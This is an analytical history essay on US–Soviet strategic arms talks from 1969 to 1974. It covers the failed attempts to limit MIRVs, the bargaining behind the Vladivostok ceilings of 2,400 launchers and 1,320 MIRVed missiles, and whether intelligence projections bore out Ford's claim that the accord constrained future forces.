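In June 1972 Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States would keep its lead in warheads throughout the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. He was right, and the lead grew from about 5,000 at the end of 1972 to 6,300 at the end of 1977. It then shrank to about 2,000 by 1985. The Soviet Union also overtook the United States during 1977 in ICBM warheads, the type that worried the Pentagon most.

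### Minuteman vulnerability and throw weight

With MIRVs, a surprise attack could destroy more missiles than it used. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos with one warhead each. An attacker has to use at least one missile for every silo it destroys, and more in practice because some will fail or miss, so it gains nothing. If each missile carries ten accurate warheads and the attacker aims two at every silo, it can attack all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve.

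American officials foresaw this. In January 1968, before the United States had tested a MIRV of its own, President Johnson's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed out that accurate MIRVs on the SS-9 could destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos. According to a June 1969 memorandum to Kissinger, 400 SS-9s with eight warheads each could send 3,200 warheads at the Minuteman force. The memorandum concluded that "a MIRV ban looks good".

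By the autumn of 1972, agencies in Washington disagreed about how serious the danger of a Soviet strike on the Minuteman missiles was. The Department of Defense history records that the defense secretary's office feared losing the United States' most accurate and quickest weapons. Without them, a president might have no option but to attack Soviet cities, which would invite the destruction of American ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a successful strike with the Soviet SS-9 missile "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and the Air Force considered the danger grossly exaggerated. Kissinger's staff argued that even a vulnerable Minuteman force would not tempt the Soviet Union to strike, because American submarines could still retaliate.

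The Air Force operated Minuteman, so it had a reason to defend it. The Chiefs had judged the SS-9's guidance and reliability, which was weak evidence about the missiles that would replace it. The submarine argument seems stronger, because it did not depend on how accurate Soviet missiles became. James Schlesinger, defense secretary from 1973, did not accept it. Poseidon warheads were too small and inaccurate to destroy silos, so submarines could deter an attack on cities but could not replace Minuteman.

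Schlesinger wanted rough equality in throw weight, which he called "essential equivalence". He thought American leads in launchers or warheads mattered much less. Kissinger's staff preferred limits that Moscow might accept, such as caps on launchers or MIRVed missiles. Senator Henry Jackson pressed the throw-weight complaint in Congress under three presidents, according to the preface to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

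Before the second round of talks, officials considered three levels for a throw-weight ceiling. Moscow would readily have accepted a ceiling at the Soviet level, which would have prevented further increases, but Kissinger thought it "of doubtful strategic value". A ceiling at the American level would have required the Soviet Union to scrap the SS-9 and its successor. The third option was a level between the two.

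### The offers to limit MIRVs

A MIRV ban would have been easiest to check before flight testing was complete. Satellites and radar could probably detect flight tests, but could not count the warheads on a missile in its silo. The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968. By June 1969 it had flown seven tests on Minuteman missiles and scheduled 21 more for the following year.

Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the SALT delegation, proposed that spring that both sides "stop where we are" by freezing launchers and banning both MIRVs and missile defences. He warned the National Security Council that if negotiators left some weapons unlimited, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Two of Kissinger's staff came to support the idea. Defense Secretary Laird agreed in June that a MIRV ban was in the American interest, but had changed his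 mind by September. The Joint Chiefs objected that a testing moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon forbade Smith to put the proposal to the Soviet delegation.

When the talks opened in November 1969, neither side raised MIRVs. Smith had no authority to do so, and he suspected that the Soviet negotiators were waiting for Congress to force the Americans to bring up the subject. Congress was applying pressure, with the Senate voting 72 to 6 for a resolution that called for an immediate suspension of offensive and defensive deployments.

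The two governments finally exchanged offers in Vienna in April 1970:

| Activity | American offer | Soviet offer | Could the other side check it without inspectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Ban | Allow | Probably |
| Production | Allow | Ban | No |
| Deployment | Ban, with on-site inspection | Ban, without inspection | Not once testing was complete |

Each side's offer left it free to do what it needed to do next. The United States was a few months from completing its tests, so a test ban would have done little harm to its program while keeping the Soviet Union from developing a working MIRV. American factories could have kept making and storing MIRVs. The Soviet offer would have let Moscow catch up in testing while the United States stopped production, and Washington could not have checked whether Soviet factories had stopped too.

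According to the briefing notes of 1972, the Soviet side was to blame because it offered limits on activities that were almost impossible to verify and then refused inspection, while the United States wanted to limit the activities that were easiest to verify. The notes describe the terms accurately but omit what Nixon's own advisers had told him. Kissinger's scientific advisers and the president's advisory committee on arms control, chaired by John McCloy, believed that American intelligence could monitor a ban on MIRVs and missile defences without inspectors. McCloy complained to Nixon in June 1970 that the demand for inspection exposed the United States to the charge that its proposal was unreasonable.

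Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger added the demand so that Moscow would refuse. He infers this motive, but from good evidence. In October 1969 Nixon told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue "we really want to hold the line on". Kissinger had also used inspection as an argument against Smith's plan that summer. The offer could satisfy the Senate with little risk that anyone would have to carry it out.

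Much less is known about how seriously Moscow meant its offer. Kieninger worked from American records, which show what Soviet negotiators said but not what their government had decided. A government that wanted to stop MIRVs would have had little reason to exempt testing in April 1970, when a test ban might still have halted the American programme. But to accept a ban, Moscow would have had to trust that the Americans had not already learned enough from their tests. After the United States completed its tests in the summer of 1970, a test ban on its own would have preserved the American lead. Kieninger acknowledges that nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted Smith's original plan.

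He identifies July 1971 as perhaps the last chance for a comprehensive agreement. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, was asking about a complete ban on missile defences, which would have removed a main justification for MIRVs, but Nixon would not let Smith pursue it. His view seems too hopeful about limiting MIRVs. By then the United States had Minuteman IIIs on alert, and it would have had to dismantle a working system of a kind the Soviet Union had not yet tested.

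Kissinger later wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the administration went ahead with MIRVs because they were the only funded offensive programme it had to set against the Soviet build-up, because it doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten Minuteman, and because the Soviets "ignored our hints" about a ban. The first reason matches the documents of the time. The second is harder to reconcile with the warnings he had received in 1969. On the third, any hints in 1969 did not come from the delegation, and the Soviets did answer the American offer in 1970, though unhelpfully.

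### Verification or advantage?

There are two main explanations for why the 1972 agreement did not limit MIRVs. One is that negotiators limited only what they could count, and nobody could count warheads. The other is that the White House wanted to cap numbers, where the Soviet Union was ahead and still building, and to leave quality unrestricted because the United States led in it.

Several historians have argued for the second. Maurer (2022), in *Competitive Arms Control*, argues that a central American aim in SALT was to steer the competition towards areas where the United States had an advantage. Green, in *The Revolution that Failed*, calls the talks "a notionally cooperative endeavor". According to Scott Sagan's summary in the *Book Review Roundtable* introduced by Mahnken, Green's explanation is partly domestic. American leaders doubted that a democracy could keep up with the Soviet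 command economy in a race for numbers, so they used agreements to limit numbers and kept their freedom to improve technology. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, accepts this reading of the 1970s and extends it to the arms reductions of the 1980s.

According to *The Double Game*, the Wilson Center's summary of Cameron's earlier book, Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon hid their real views on the arms race to meet public demands. The MIRV offer of April 1970 fits this description well.

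The two explanations predict different White House behaviour before the summer of 1970. If verification had been the obstacle, the White House should have been keenest on a ban before testing was complete, when a ban was easiest to check. Instead it refused a moratorium, kept testing and demanded inspections that its own scientists thought unnecessary. The verification problem later became severe, partly because of American policy. Even then it did not rule out every limit, since in 1974 the two sides agreed to cap MIRVed missiles at 1,320 each without inspectors.

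Officials' statements at the time also favour the second explanation. Nixon told Kissinger, Laird and the Joint Chiefs in August 1971, "We are not gonna freeze ourselves". Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage.

There are still reasons to doubt that the whole outcome was a strategy. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative on the SALT delegation, presents Nixon and Kissinger as wanting an agreement for the sake of détente and caring little about its details. Nixon told Kissinger in May 1972 that he couldn't care less about SALT. But he could be indifferent to the agreement and still insist on keeping MIRVs out of it, as he did consistently for three years.

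Sagan's objection is harder to dismiss. He thinks Green gives too little weight to military organizations, and cites the Strategic Air Command's success in evading civilian instructions about which targets to spare. The Joint Chiefs had been pressing for faster MIRV development since early 1967, and they approved Johnson's negotiating position only after the first MIRV test. Neither Nixon nor the military wanted a MIRV ban, so the record can't show what would have happened if Nixon had wanted one.

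Whether or not leaving MIRVs unlimited was a strategy, Kissinger regretted it within a year. In March 1973 he told the new head of the SALT delegation that without limits on Soviet MIRVs "we are going to have an unbelievable strategic problem". That May he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, which would have left the United States with several hundred MIRVed land-based missiles and the Soviet Union with none. Brezhnev flatly refused. In August Kissinger privately called the American position on MIRVs "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

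## How the numbers 2,400 and 1,320 were chosen

In the autumn of 1972, officials in Washington began preparing for the treaty that would replace the Interim Agreement. They worked out their positions in the Verification Panel, a committee of senior officials from the main agencies that Kissinger chaired. The members agreed that each side should have the same total of missile launchers and heavy bombers, in whatever mix it liked, but not on how high the total should be. According to the Department of Defense history, they considered three levels:

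| Ceiling for each side | Basis | Kissinger's view |
|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | The American force | Moscow would have to cut its SS-9s and probably wouldn't |
| 2,500 | The Soviet force | Easiest to negotiate, but Congress might not pay for a build-up to match |
| About 1,500 | Large cuts by both sides | Good for the strategic balance, but needed more work |

Two years later Ford and Brezhnev settled on 2,400, near the top of this range, and agreed that no more than 1,320 of each side's missiles could have MIRVs.

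### The offers that failed

In May 1973 Washington instructed its delegation to make a first offer of 2,350 for each side, exactly halfway between the two forces. The military would have accepted a higher figure. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Kissinger that he would rather have equal totals, "even at the 2500 level", than an agreement that gave the Soviet Union more launchers.

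The offer also included a freeze on land-based MIRVs, which Brezhnev refused when Kissinger raised it that May. Moscow made no substantive counterproposal until October 1973, when it proposed to hold each side's missiles at the number in service on the day of signature and to let only some of them carry MIRVs. It also wanted to ban any new generation of submarine missile, which would have stopped Trident.

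American proposals were just as lopsided. In September 1973 Odeen and Sonnenfeldt reviewed five options for limiting MIRVs and told Kissinger that all five would let the United States finish its Minuteman and Poseidon programmes but make the Soviet Union stop at least one new ICBM. They warned that Washington would have to limit some of its own real programmes to get limits on Soviet ones. But the next proposal, early in 1974, followed the same pattern. It would have allowed each side the same throw weight for its MIRVed ICBMs, and the White House staff and the Pentagon preferred versions that set this at 1.3 million pounds, the throw weight of the 550 Minuteman IIIs in the American plan.

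The two governments then bargained over numbers of MIRVed missiles. In March 1974 Brezhnev offered 1,100 for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. Washington refused, partly because it would have had to hold its number steady while the Soviet Union caught up. In June, at Nixon's last summit with Brezhnev, the United States offered to extend the Interim Agreement to 1979, with 1,100 MIRVed launchers for itself and 700 for the Soviet Union. Kissinger (1974), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, gave the American figure as 1,150 and described it as the planned level for 1979, though by October he too was saying 1,100. The CIA thought the Soviet Union could have about 1,000 by around 1980. Under the American offer, the United States could therefore carry out all or nearly all of its plan, while the Soviet Union would have to stay about 300 missiles below the level the CIA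 thought it could reach. Brezhnev rejected the offer.

When Ford became president in August 1974, the Pentagon preferred a much lower total of 1,700 launchers and bombers for each side. According to the Department of Defense history, this would have forced the Soviet Union to give up several hundred launchers and its new SS-18 missile, while the United States carried out its planned programmes and retired some older weapons. A Soviet force of 2,500 would have had to shrink by 800. It is less clear how the American programmes would have fitted under the ceiling, because the planned force that Kissinger described that autumn was 276 above it. Perhaps the Pentagon was ready to retire some of the 450 single-warhead Minuteman missiles. Pentagon officials also argued that a ceiling was pointless if both sides could build far beyond the programmes they already had in mind.

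Kissinger was less demanding, and said on 15 August 1974, in Ford's first week in office, that he wanted a ceiling "beyond which we wouldn't go anyway". The June offer had failed six weeks earlier, and he was looking for terms that Moscow might accept. Two weeks later, he asked Schlesinger about giving the Soviet Union an advantage in launchers in return for an American advantage in MIRVs. Schlesinger, who cared more about throw weight, dismissed the idea. Kissinger's remark about the ceiling describes the American offers of 1974 well, though one remark is weak evidence of a policy.

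By then the two governments had put off a permanent treaty and agreed to aim for one that would last until 1985. Kissinger argued that a shorter agreement would expire in the middle of both sides' modernization programmes, whereas in 1985 those programmes would be nearly finished and both sides would have less incentive to start another round.

### Why Washington insisted on equal totals

When Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972, it adopted an amendment by Senator Jackson. The amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to intercontinental forces inferior to the Soviet Union's. Jackson and others objected that the freeze had allowed the Soviet Union about 2,350 missile launchers and the United States 1,710. The amendment did not bind the president, but a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and officials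 regarded Jackson as the key senator. Nixon had let him choose the Joint Chiefs' representative on the delegation.

At a National Security Council (1974) meeting on 7 October, Ford and his advisers argued over whether equality mattered. Kissinger described a possible trade in which the Soviet Union would have 200 more launchers and bombers and the United States 300 more MIRVed missiles, perhaps 1,350 against 1,050. Schlesinger objected that this would violate the Jackson amendment and that the public would notice unequal totals. He thought that once a country had 600 or 700 MIRVed missiles, another 300 were worth considerably less. General George Brown, who had succeeded Moorer, agreed and said the United States already had more MIRV capacity than it needed. Kissinger replied that if 300 extra MIRVed missiles would help little, 200 extra launchers would do little harm.

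Ford sided with Kissinger. He told Schlesinger he would be happy to defend the trade on the floor of Congress, because weapons on targets mattered more than numbers of launchers. He also asked what use a right to more launchers would be if the United States had no programme to build them and Congress would not pay for one. Schlesinger answered that the treaty would run for 11 years, and that a future government should not have to live with unequal numbers because of what the current one could afford.

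Kissinger seems to have been right about the military value of 200 launchers, and nobody at the meeting showed what the Soviet Union could do with them. Schlesinger's better argument was that both left and right would criticize a treaty with unequal totals. He advised Ford to wait until after the 1976 election if he wanted one. Ford never tested whether he could win the debate in Congress, and by November he was telling Brezhnev that only equivalence was politically possible.

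Equal totals could still have been set at 1,700 or 2,500. Kissinger thought he might, with difficulty, get agreement on 2,500 within a year. A total of 2,200 or 2,300 might also be possible, but anything much lower would cut into the Soviet programme. He believed Moscow would accept that only under threat of a massive American build-up, which Ford doubted Congress would fund. Schlesinger thought the Soviet Union might come down to 2,300 or 2,400.

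A high ceiling was much easier for the United States to accept. Schlesinger said that the country could reach 2,600 by keeping its old B-52 bombers and Polaris missiles alongside the new weapons, at a cost of about a billion dollars a year. If it didn't want to spend the money, it could stay below the ceiling. An equal ceiling at the Soviet level therefore required no cuts from either side, whereas one at the American level required the Soviet Union to scrap about 300 weapons. Without a credible threat to outbuild the Soviet Union, the United States could get equal numbers only by accepting a figure near the Soviet one.

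Some of those present disliked this direction. Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said an agreement that left both sides' programmes unchanged would "just be rewarding the Soviet military". Kissinger said he would struggle to defend a ceiling of 2,500 with no limits on MIRVs, even to himself. In his September briefing he had also pointed out that the United States would have to make concessions in the negotiations to gain rights on paper that it might never use.

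### From Moscow to Vladivostok

When Kissinger visited Moscow in October 1974, Brezhnev proposed a ten-year agreement with 2,400 launchers and bombers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States. He justified the difference as compensation for British and French submarine missiles.

Kissinger reported to Ford that the current American programme had 1,976 launchers and bombers, so even the lower limit of 2,200 would not affect it. Building up to that limit would mean keeping obsolete weapons or buying extra new ones, and he considered both expensive and unnecessary. He did not think the Soviet Union could turn its additional 200 into a meaningful strategic advantage. He still advised Ford to press for equal numbers because of the political reaction at home. Brezhnev was willing to grant the United States the right to 2,400 in 1985 if it promised not to use it.

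In November the White House sent back a counterproposal in two stages:

| Limit | US until end of 1983 | USSR until end of 1983 | Each side in 1984–85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers and bombers | 2,200 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,320 | 1,120 | 1,320 |

Until 1984, the United States would have 200 fewer launchers than the Soviet Union but 200 more MIRVed missiles. The counterproposal also included limits of 250 new bombers, 288 missiles on Trident submarines and 180 new heavy ICBMs.

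Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok on 23 November. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Vladivostok Summit* (1974) records their conversations. On the train from the airport, Brezhnev said the two countries had gone about arms control the wrong way and achieved no real limitation. That evening he complained that the American position had stiffened since October. He still wanted the United States to promise in a letter that it would not build the last 200. Kissinger told him a secret letter would be dangerous in Washington and might not bind the next president.

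Brezhnev then asked Kissinger what he thought of keeping both differences for all ten years. Kissinger said he would personally prefer it on strategic grounds, because the last 200 American weapons "would not be very good systems". But domestic politics ruled it out. Ford agreed on the substance and said that opponents could use an unequal agreement against him in the coming election and bring in an administration less committed to détente.

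Gromyko replied that the Soviet public could ask questions too, about American bases in Europe and the nuclear weapons of Britain and France. Ford offered to give up Rota, an American submarine base in Spain, in 1984. Brezhnev also asked how the United States could reach 2,400 without digging new silos. Kissinger explained that the United States would slightly delay Trident and the B-1 so that it did not have to retire old weapons before 1984, and would then keep some B-52s and Polaris missiles.

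After a break, Brezhnev dropped the two stages. He proposed 2,400 launchers and bombers and 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each side throughout the agreement. Gromyko called giving up the Soviet Union's 200-launcher lead an enormous concession. By Kissinger's own account, the United States did not plan to have the extra weapons this allowed it. In exchange for the lead, the Soviet Union no longer had to wait until 1984 for the right to as many MIRVed missiles as the United States.

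Kissinger asked whether the smaller limits on bombers, Trident and heavy missiles would remain. Brezhnev and Gromyko preferred to let each side choose its own mix. The next morning, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974), Brezhnev proposed to ban bomber-carried missiles with a range of more than 3,000 kilometres. Ford would accept this if the Soviet Union put MIRVs on no more than 200 heavy missiles. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, argued for accepting, but Gromyko told Brezhnev that a limit on heavy missiles was out of the question. After a break of almost an hour, the two leaders dropped both limits.

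Kissinger said he would bet any amount that the Soviet Union would not put MIRVs on more than 200 heavy missiles and that the United States would not build the long-range missiles for its bombers. Dobrynin had also told the Soviet delegation that it would not want more than 200. Each government therefore kept a right that one of its own officials at the table expected it not to use. Kissinger was wrong about the heavy missiles. By 1984, the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s, and Norris and colleagues count all of them as MIRVed.

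### How much slack the ceilings left

Kissinger's figure of 1,976 consisted of 1,000 ICBMs, 496 Poseidon missiles, 240 Trident missiles and 240 B-1 bombers. It left out the older Polaris missiles and the B-52s, which he assumed the United States would retire. The slack in the table below is calculated from that plan. The last two rows show the limits that the White House proposed in November and the leaders dropped at Vladivostok.

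| Limit | American plan | Ceiling | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All launchers and bombers | 1,976 | 2,400 | 424 |
| MIRVed missiles | 550 + 496 + 240 = 1,286 | 1,320 | 34 |
| Trident missiles | 240 | 288 | 48 |
| New bombers | 240 | 250 | 10 |

The overall ceiling was about 21 per cent above the planned force. The MIRV ceiling was less than 3 per cent above the planned MIRV force, so the plan is the most likely source of the figure 1,320. That figure is also exactly 55 per cent of 2,400, which may be a coincidence.

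The United States could add 424 weapons to its planned force under the 2,400 limit, but the 1,320 limit allowed at most 34 of them to be MIRVed missiles. The rest had to be bombers or single-warhead missiles. At Vladivostok, Kissinger warned Brezhnev that the United States could still put MIRVs on its other 450 Minutemen. Together with the planned force, these would have brought the total to 1,736 MIRVed missiles, 416 above the limit. The limit therefore ruled out a build-up that the United States could have carried out but had not planned.

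The figure of 1,976 is also less firm than it looks. Kissinger told the National Security Council in October that the United States had "no formal program for the 1980s" and that its projections stopped at about 1980. Schlesinger pointed out that Trident and the B-1 would not all be in service until 1985. How much slack there was depends heavily on what one assumes about the old weapons:

| American force | Total | Slack under 2,400 |
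|---|---|---|
| New weapons in service, old ones retired | 1,976 | 424 |
| Force in October 1974 | About 2,156 | About 244 |
| New weapons plus 250 B-52s | About 2,250 | About 150 |
| New weapons plus all the B-52s and Polaris missiles | About 2,600 | About −200 |

The October total is the sum of the numbers Kissinger gave the meeting, and Schlesinger supplied the last two totals. The first row is the best guide to what the United States intended. Kissinger said the government was keeping about 50 older ICBMs and 200 older B-52s only until it had an agreement, and would have preferred to retire them already to save money. The old weapons made it look as if the United States could use its full allowance of 2,400, but nobody at the meeting argued that it needed them.

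American officials used a figure of about 2,500 for the planned Soviet force, made up of 1,400 ICBMs, 950 submarine missiles and 150 bombers. By this measure, a ceiling of 2,400 was binding on the Soviet Union, because its slack was −100 and it would have to give up about 4 per cent of its planned force.

But American officials did not take their numbers from a Soviet plan. Kissinger described the 2,500 as the projected Soviet level under the Interim Agreement, and the numbers nearly match the missile totals that agreement allowed after a full exchange of old launchers for new (1,408 and 950), plus the bombers. The 1972 freeze had therefore become the starting point for the 1974 ceiling. Kissinger also called the Soviet bombers obsolete and said that Moscow had not built a new heavy bomber since the late 1950s. If they are left out, as Kissinger left out the B-52s, the planned Soviet force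 falls to 2,350, which is 50 below the ceiling. Moscow could make most or all of the cuts the ceiling required by retiring aircraft that it might have retired anyway, and Brezhnev had proposed 2,400 for his own side.

The Soviet Union had more room under the MIRV ceiling. The CIA's figure of about 1,000 MIRVed missiles by around 1980 would leave about 320 to spare, though the agreement was to run for another five years. Kissinger presented the ceiling to Brezhnev as an opportunity, telling him that the Soviet Union could easily reach 1,320 by 1985.

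### What the accord covered and left out

On 10 December 1974, the two governments agreed on an aide-memoire, a short written record of the terms. They were to turn it into a treaty during 1975.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Duration | October 1977 to the end of 1985 |
| Launchers and bombers | 2,400 for each side, in any mix |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,320 for each side, on land or at sea |
| Bombers | Each counts as one, but missiles on bombers count individually if their range is over 600 km |
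| ICBM silos | No new ones, and changes in size of no more than 10 to 15 per cent |
| Modernization and replacement | Allowed |

Under the bomber rule, an aircraft with 15 longer-range missiles would count as 15 toward the ceiling, while an aircraft with 15 short-range missiles would count as one. The rule therefore did not affect the short-range missiles that the United States was putting on its B-52s and planned to put on the B-1.

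The accord did not limit the number of warheads on a missile. Kissinger told Brezhnev that once the United States detected a MIRVed missile, "we don't care if it has three or 23 warheads". Each would count as one missile, and the United States wanted to count every missile of a type it had seen tested with MIRVs. Before the summit, Kissinger had argued in Washington that American satellites could also identify the new Soviet missiles because the Soviet Union had to rebuild its silos to fit them. This made it possible to limit MIRVed missiles without inspectors, but both sides could still add warheads to the missiles they were allowed.

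The accord also left throw weight unlimited, although Schlesinger had spent the year arguing that it mattered most. It did not cover American forward-based systems, British and French weapons or Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. The Soviet side received only Ford's promise about Rota, which he intended to confirm in a letter when the two leaders signed the treaty. The negotiators still had to settle how to treat mobile ICBMs, cruise missiles and the new Soviet Backfire bomber.

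Schlesinger was content with the result. On 2 December he told the National Security Council that throw-weight limits would have been better for both sides, but that the United States could still build Trident, the B-1 and a larger ICBM, the M-X, and could increase its throw weight if necessary.

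## Whether the Vladivostok ceiling lowered future forces

On 2 December 1974, Ford told reporters that the Vladivostok ceilings were well below the forces the two countries could otherwise have expected over the next ten years. The first reporter he called on said that the accord let the nuclear build-up go ahead, and asked how many billions of dollars it would cost, according to the White House transcript, *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States* (1974). Ford replied that the accord capped future build-ups and even reduced part of the present one.

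Both had a point, because they compared the ceiling of 2,400 with different things. The United States had about 2,150 missile launchers and bombers and planned to have 1,976, so it could carry out its whole programme and still have room to add more. Ford compared the ceiling with the forces, mainly Soviet, that were projected without an agreement. Whether he was right depends on intelligence estimates that the public could not see, and on how much anyone in Washington could know about Soviet plans for 1985.

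### From "could" to "would"

That morning Ford had explained his confidence to his advisers. He said he would have liked a ceiling of 1,700 or 2,000, but the minimum, median and maximum projections he had seen from the intelligence agencies were all above the limit he had negotiated. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, showed a chart and said the same was true of MIRVs. Ford asked how much of this they could safely release. According to the National Security Council minutes, Colby warned that many of the projections were matters of judgement and "might be open to attack".

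Schlesinger suggested two safer claims: that everybody accepted that the Soviet programme could exceed 2,400, and that the new limit was lower than the numbers in the Interim Agreement. The second is true for the Soviet Union only if one adds about 150 bombers to the 2,358 missile launchers that the Interim Agreement allowed it. For the United States, the new ceiling was far above the old one of 1,710 launchers, even after adding its bombers.

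Schlesinger's first statement was sound, but it was only about what the Soviet Union could do. Kissinger kept to the same wording that morning. Five days later, at a news conference printed in *The Department of State Bulletin* (1974), he went further and said that all the intelligence estimates agreed that the Soviet Union would build considerably larger forces without the accord. Analysts can use a country's shipyards and its past rate of digging silos to judge what it could build. To judge what it would build, they also have to know what its leaders want, and Colby's warning applied mostly to judgments about those intentions.

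Kissinger told the reporters it was fair to compare the ceiling with existing forces or with what the intelligence agencies thought would have happened without an agreement. He rejected comparisons with "some abstract model". He didn't mention the planned US force, the comparison that made the ceiling look loosest for the United States, although he had himself given Ford the figure of 1,976.

Kissinger guessed that the Soviet Union would have to give up about 5 per cent of its existing forces, which was a fair estimate. *SALT Two* (Sloss 1978), an assessment that a State Department official evidently wrote within months of the summit, put the Soviet force at 2,548, so a ceiling of 2,400 required a cut of 148, or 6 per cent. But it also counted 2,147 American weapons, including some bombers in storage, so the United States could add 253. Together the two countries had 4,695 weapons and could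 have 4,800 under the accord, so even by Kissinger's first comparison, with existing forces, the ceiling allowed a slight increase in the combined total.

### What the estimates could support

The projections came from the National Intelligence Estimates, the American intelligence agencies' joint assessments of Soviet forces. NIE 11-3/8-74, which covered the period to 1985, was ten days old when Ford and Brezhnev reached their agreement. Estimates of this kind presented several alternatives rather than a single forecast. The 1972 edition, CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*, described five alternative Soviet forces and discussed which courses Moscow was likely to take. Ford's minimum, median and maximum presumably summarized a similar set.

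American officials already put the Soviet force at about 2,500, so any projection in which the Soviet Union did not shrink its force would have exceeded the ceiling of 2,400. All three projections, even the minimum, were above the ceiling, but this showed little more than the 5 per cent cut that Kissinger had mentioned. To show that the accord prevented a large build-up, Ford needed projections far above 2,400, and neither he nor Colby gave any launcher figures in their exchange.

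A reporter cited a projection that under the accord the United States would have about 11,000 warheads by 1985 and the Soviet Union 8,000 or 9,000. Kissinger answered that without the accord the Soviet Union alone would have had more than 11,000, and perhaps 20,000. The last row of the table below shows Norris and colleagues' estimate of how many warheads the Soviet Union had in the end.

| Soviet warheads in 1985 | Number |
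|---|---|
| Projection with the accord, as cited by a reporter | 8,000–9,000 |
| Kissinger's range without the accord | 11,000–20,000 |
| Later estimate of the actual force | 10,012 |

The accord could reduce the number of warheads only indirectly, through its limit of 1,320 MIRVed missiles. If those missiles carried six warheads each on average and the other 1,080 permitted weapons carried one each, the Soviet total would be:

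1,320 × 6 + 1,080 × 1 = 9,000

This matches the reporter's figure. But if the MIRVed missiles carried ten warheads each, the same ceilings would allow 14,280 warheads, well within Kissinger's range for a world with no accord. Much of the apparent reduction therefore depended on how many warheads Soviet designers chose to put on each missile, which the accord did not limit.

The top of Kissinger's range, 20,000 warheads, also requires strong assumptions. At six warheads per missile, it would take more than 3,300 MIRVed missiles, when the whole Soviet force was about 2,500 launchers and bombers. The Soviet Union would have needed to build far more missiles, put many more warheads on each, or both. This was perhaps possible in ten years, but it was closer to the all-out arms race Ford had mentioned separately than to the most likely outcome.

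### How the projections held up

The best later check on the launcher projections is the Soviet government's own count. When the two countries signed SALT II in June 1979, they exchanged data on their forces for the first time, and the Soviet Union declared 2,504 launchers and bombers, almost exactly the figure American officials had been using in 1974. Friel (2012) also gives figures from during the SALT II talks, with more than 2,500 for the Soviet Union and more than 2,000 for the United States.

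The minimum projection was therefore right in a narrow sense, because the Soviet force stayed above the ceiling of 2,400. The Senate did not approve the treaty that would have given the ceiling legal force, and Norris and colleagues still count 2,538 Soviet launchers and bombers at the end of 1985. Ford's 5 per cent cut did not happen in the period he was talking about.

The Soviet force also did not grow much. By the same estimates, its total was 2,562 at the end of 1977, just after the Interim Agreement expired, and slightly lower eight years later. But the two governments went on observing limits by mutual consent, so these totals do not show what Moscow would have done without them, or whether the higher projections were wrong. A decade after Vladivostok, the Federation of American Scientists argued that the two SALT agreements had restricted Soviet expansion, though that judgement covered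 the later treaty's limits as well as the 1974 ceiling.

Kissinger also told the National Security Council that "we know they plan 200 or more mobiles", meaning mobile ICBMs, which would now have to fit under the ceiling. The Soviet Union did not begin to deploy its main mobile ICBM, the SS-25, until 1985. But SALT II included a ban on an earlier mobile missile, the SS-16, so either Kissinger was too sure of the plan or that later agreement helped to stop it.

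The outcome cannot settle whether the ceiling lowered future forces, so it matters more whether there was reason to expect a build-up without it. Sloss had little doubt that both countries could build far beyond the 2,400 ceiling in a decade, but he was much less sure that either would have. The new Soviet ICBMs appeared to be replacing old ones. He could not see what military use Moscow would have for many more than the 950 submarine missiles it was already allowed. Its only active long-range bomber programme was the Backfire, which the accord apparently did not count. He thought both countries had decided to spend their money on MIRVs instead of extra launchers.

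Intelligence analysts writing just after the accord expected something similar for submarines, at least in the short term. In a *National Intelligence Estimate* published in the State Department's historical records, they forecast 62 modern missile submarines by the late 1970s, with the last one probably already under construction. This was also the limit in the Interim Agreement, so they did not predict a surge in submarines as soon as it expired. They thought a ceiling of 2,400 would require some reductions and probably a different mix of weapons. They were uncertain about what would happen after about 1980.

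*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig's study of Soviet programmes, describes the increase in ICBM warheads as central to Soviet modernization in the 1970s. This also suggests that launchers were not the main goal, though it doesn't establish how many Moscow would have built without an agreement.

Ford's claim was stronger for MIRVed missiles. Kissinger told the National Security Council that the Soviet Union had wanted 1,000 of them in a five-year agreement, and that Washington knew this was its minimum programme. In the data exchanged in June 1979, the Soviet Union declared 752 MIRVed launchers, so the programme was somewhat late but under way. The Soviet Union had deployed them over about four and a half years, at roughly 165 a year. At that pace it would have reached the ceiling of 1,320 before the end of 1982, three years before the accord was due to expire.

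The Soviet Union could probably have built MIRVed missiles faster than the 120 a year it needed to reach 1,320 over the term of the accord. Sloss noted that it had deployed 250 to 300 ICBMs a year at the height of the SS-9 and SS-11 programmes, and had dug new silos for all of them. He also raised the possibility that a limit might slow Soviet MIRV deployment even before the Soviet Union reached it. Moscow had gained recognition as an equal in MIRVed missiles years before it could match the United States, and might now feel less hurry to catch up.

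### The estimates' own weaknesses

American forecasts of Soviet forces were generally too high in the 1950s and, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, tended to be too low in the 1960s. An official in 1974 could reasonably have feared either mistake.

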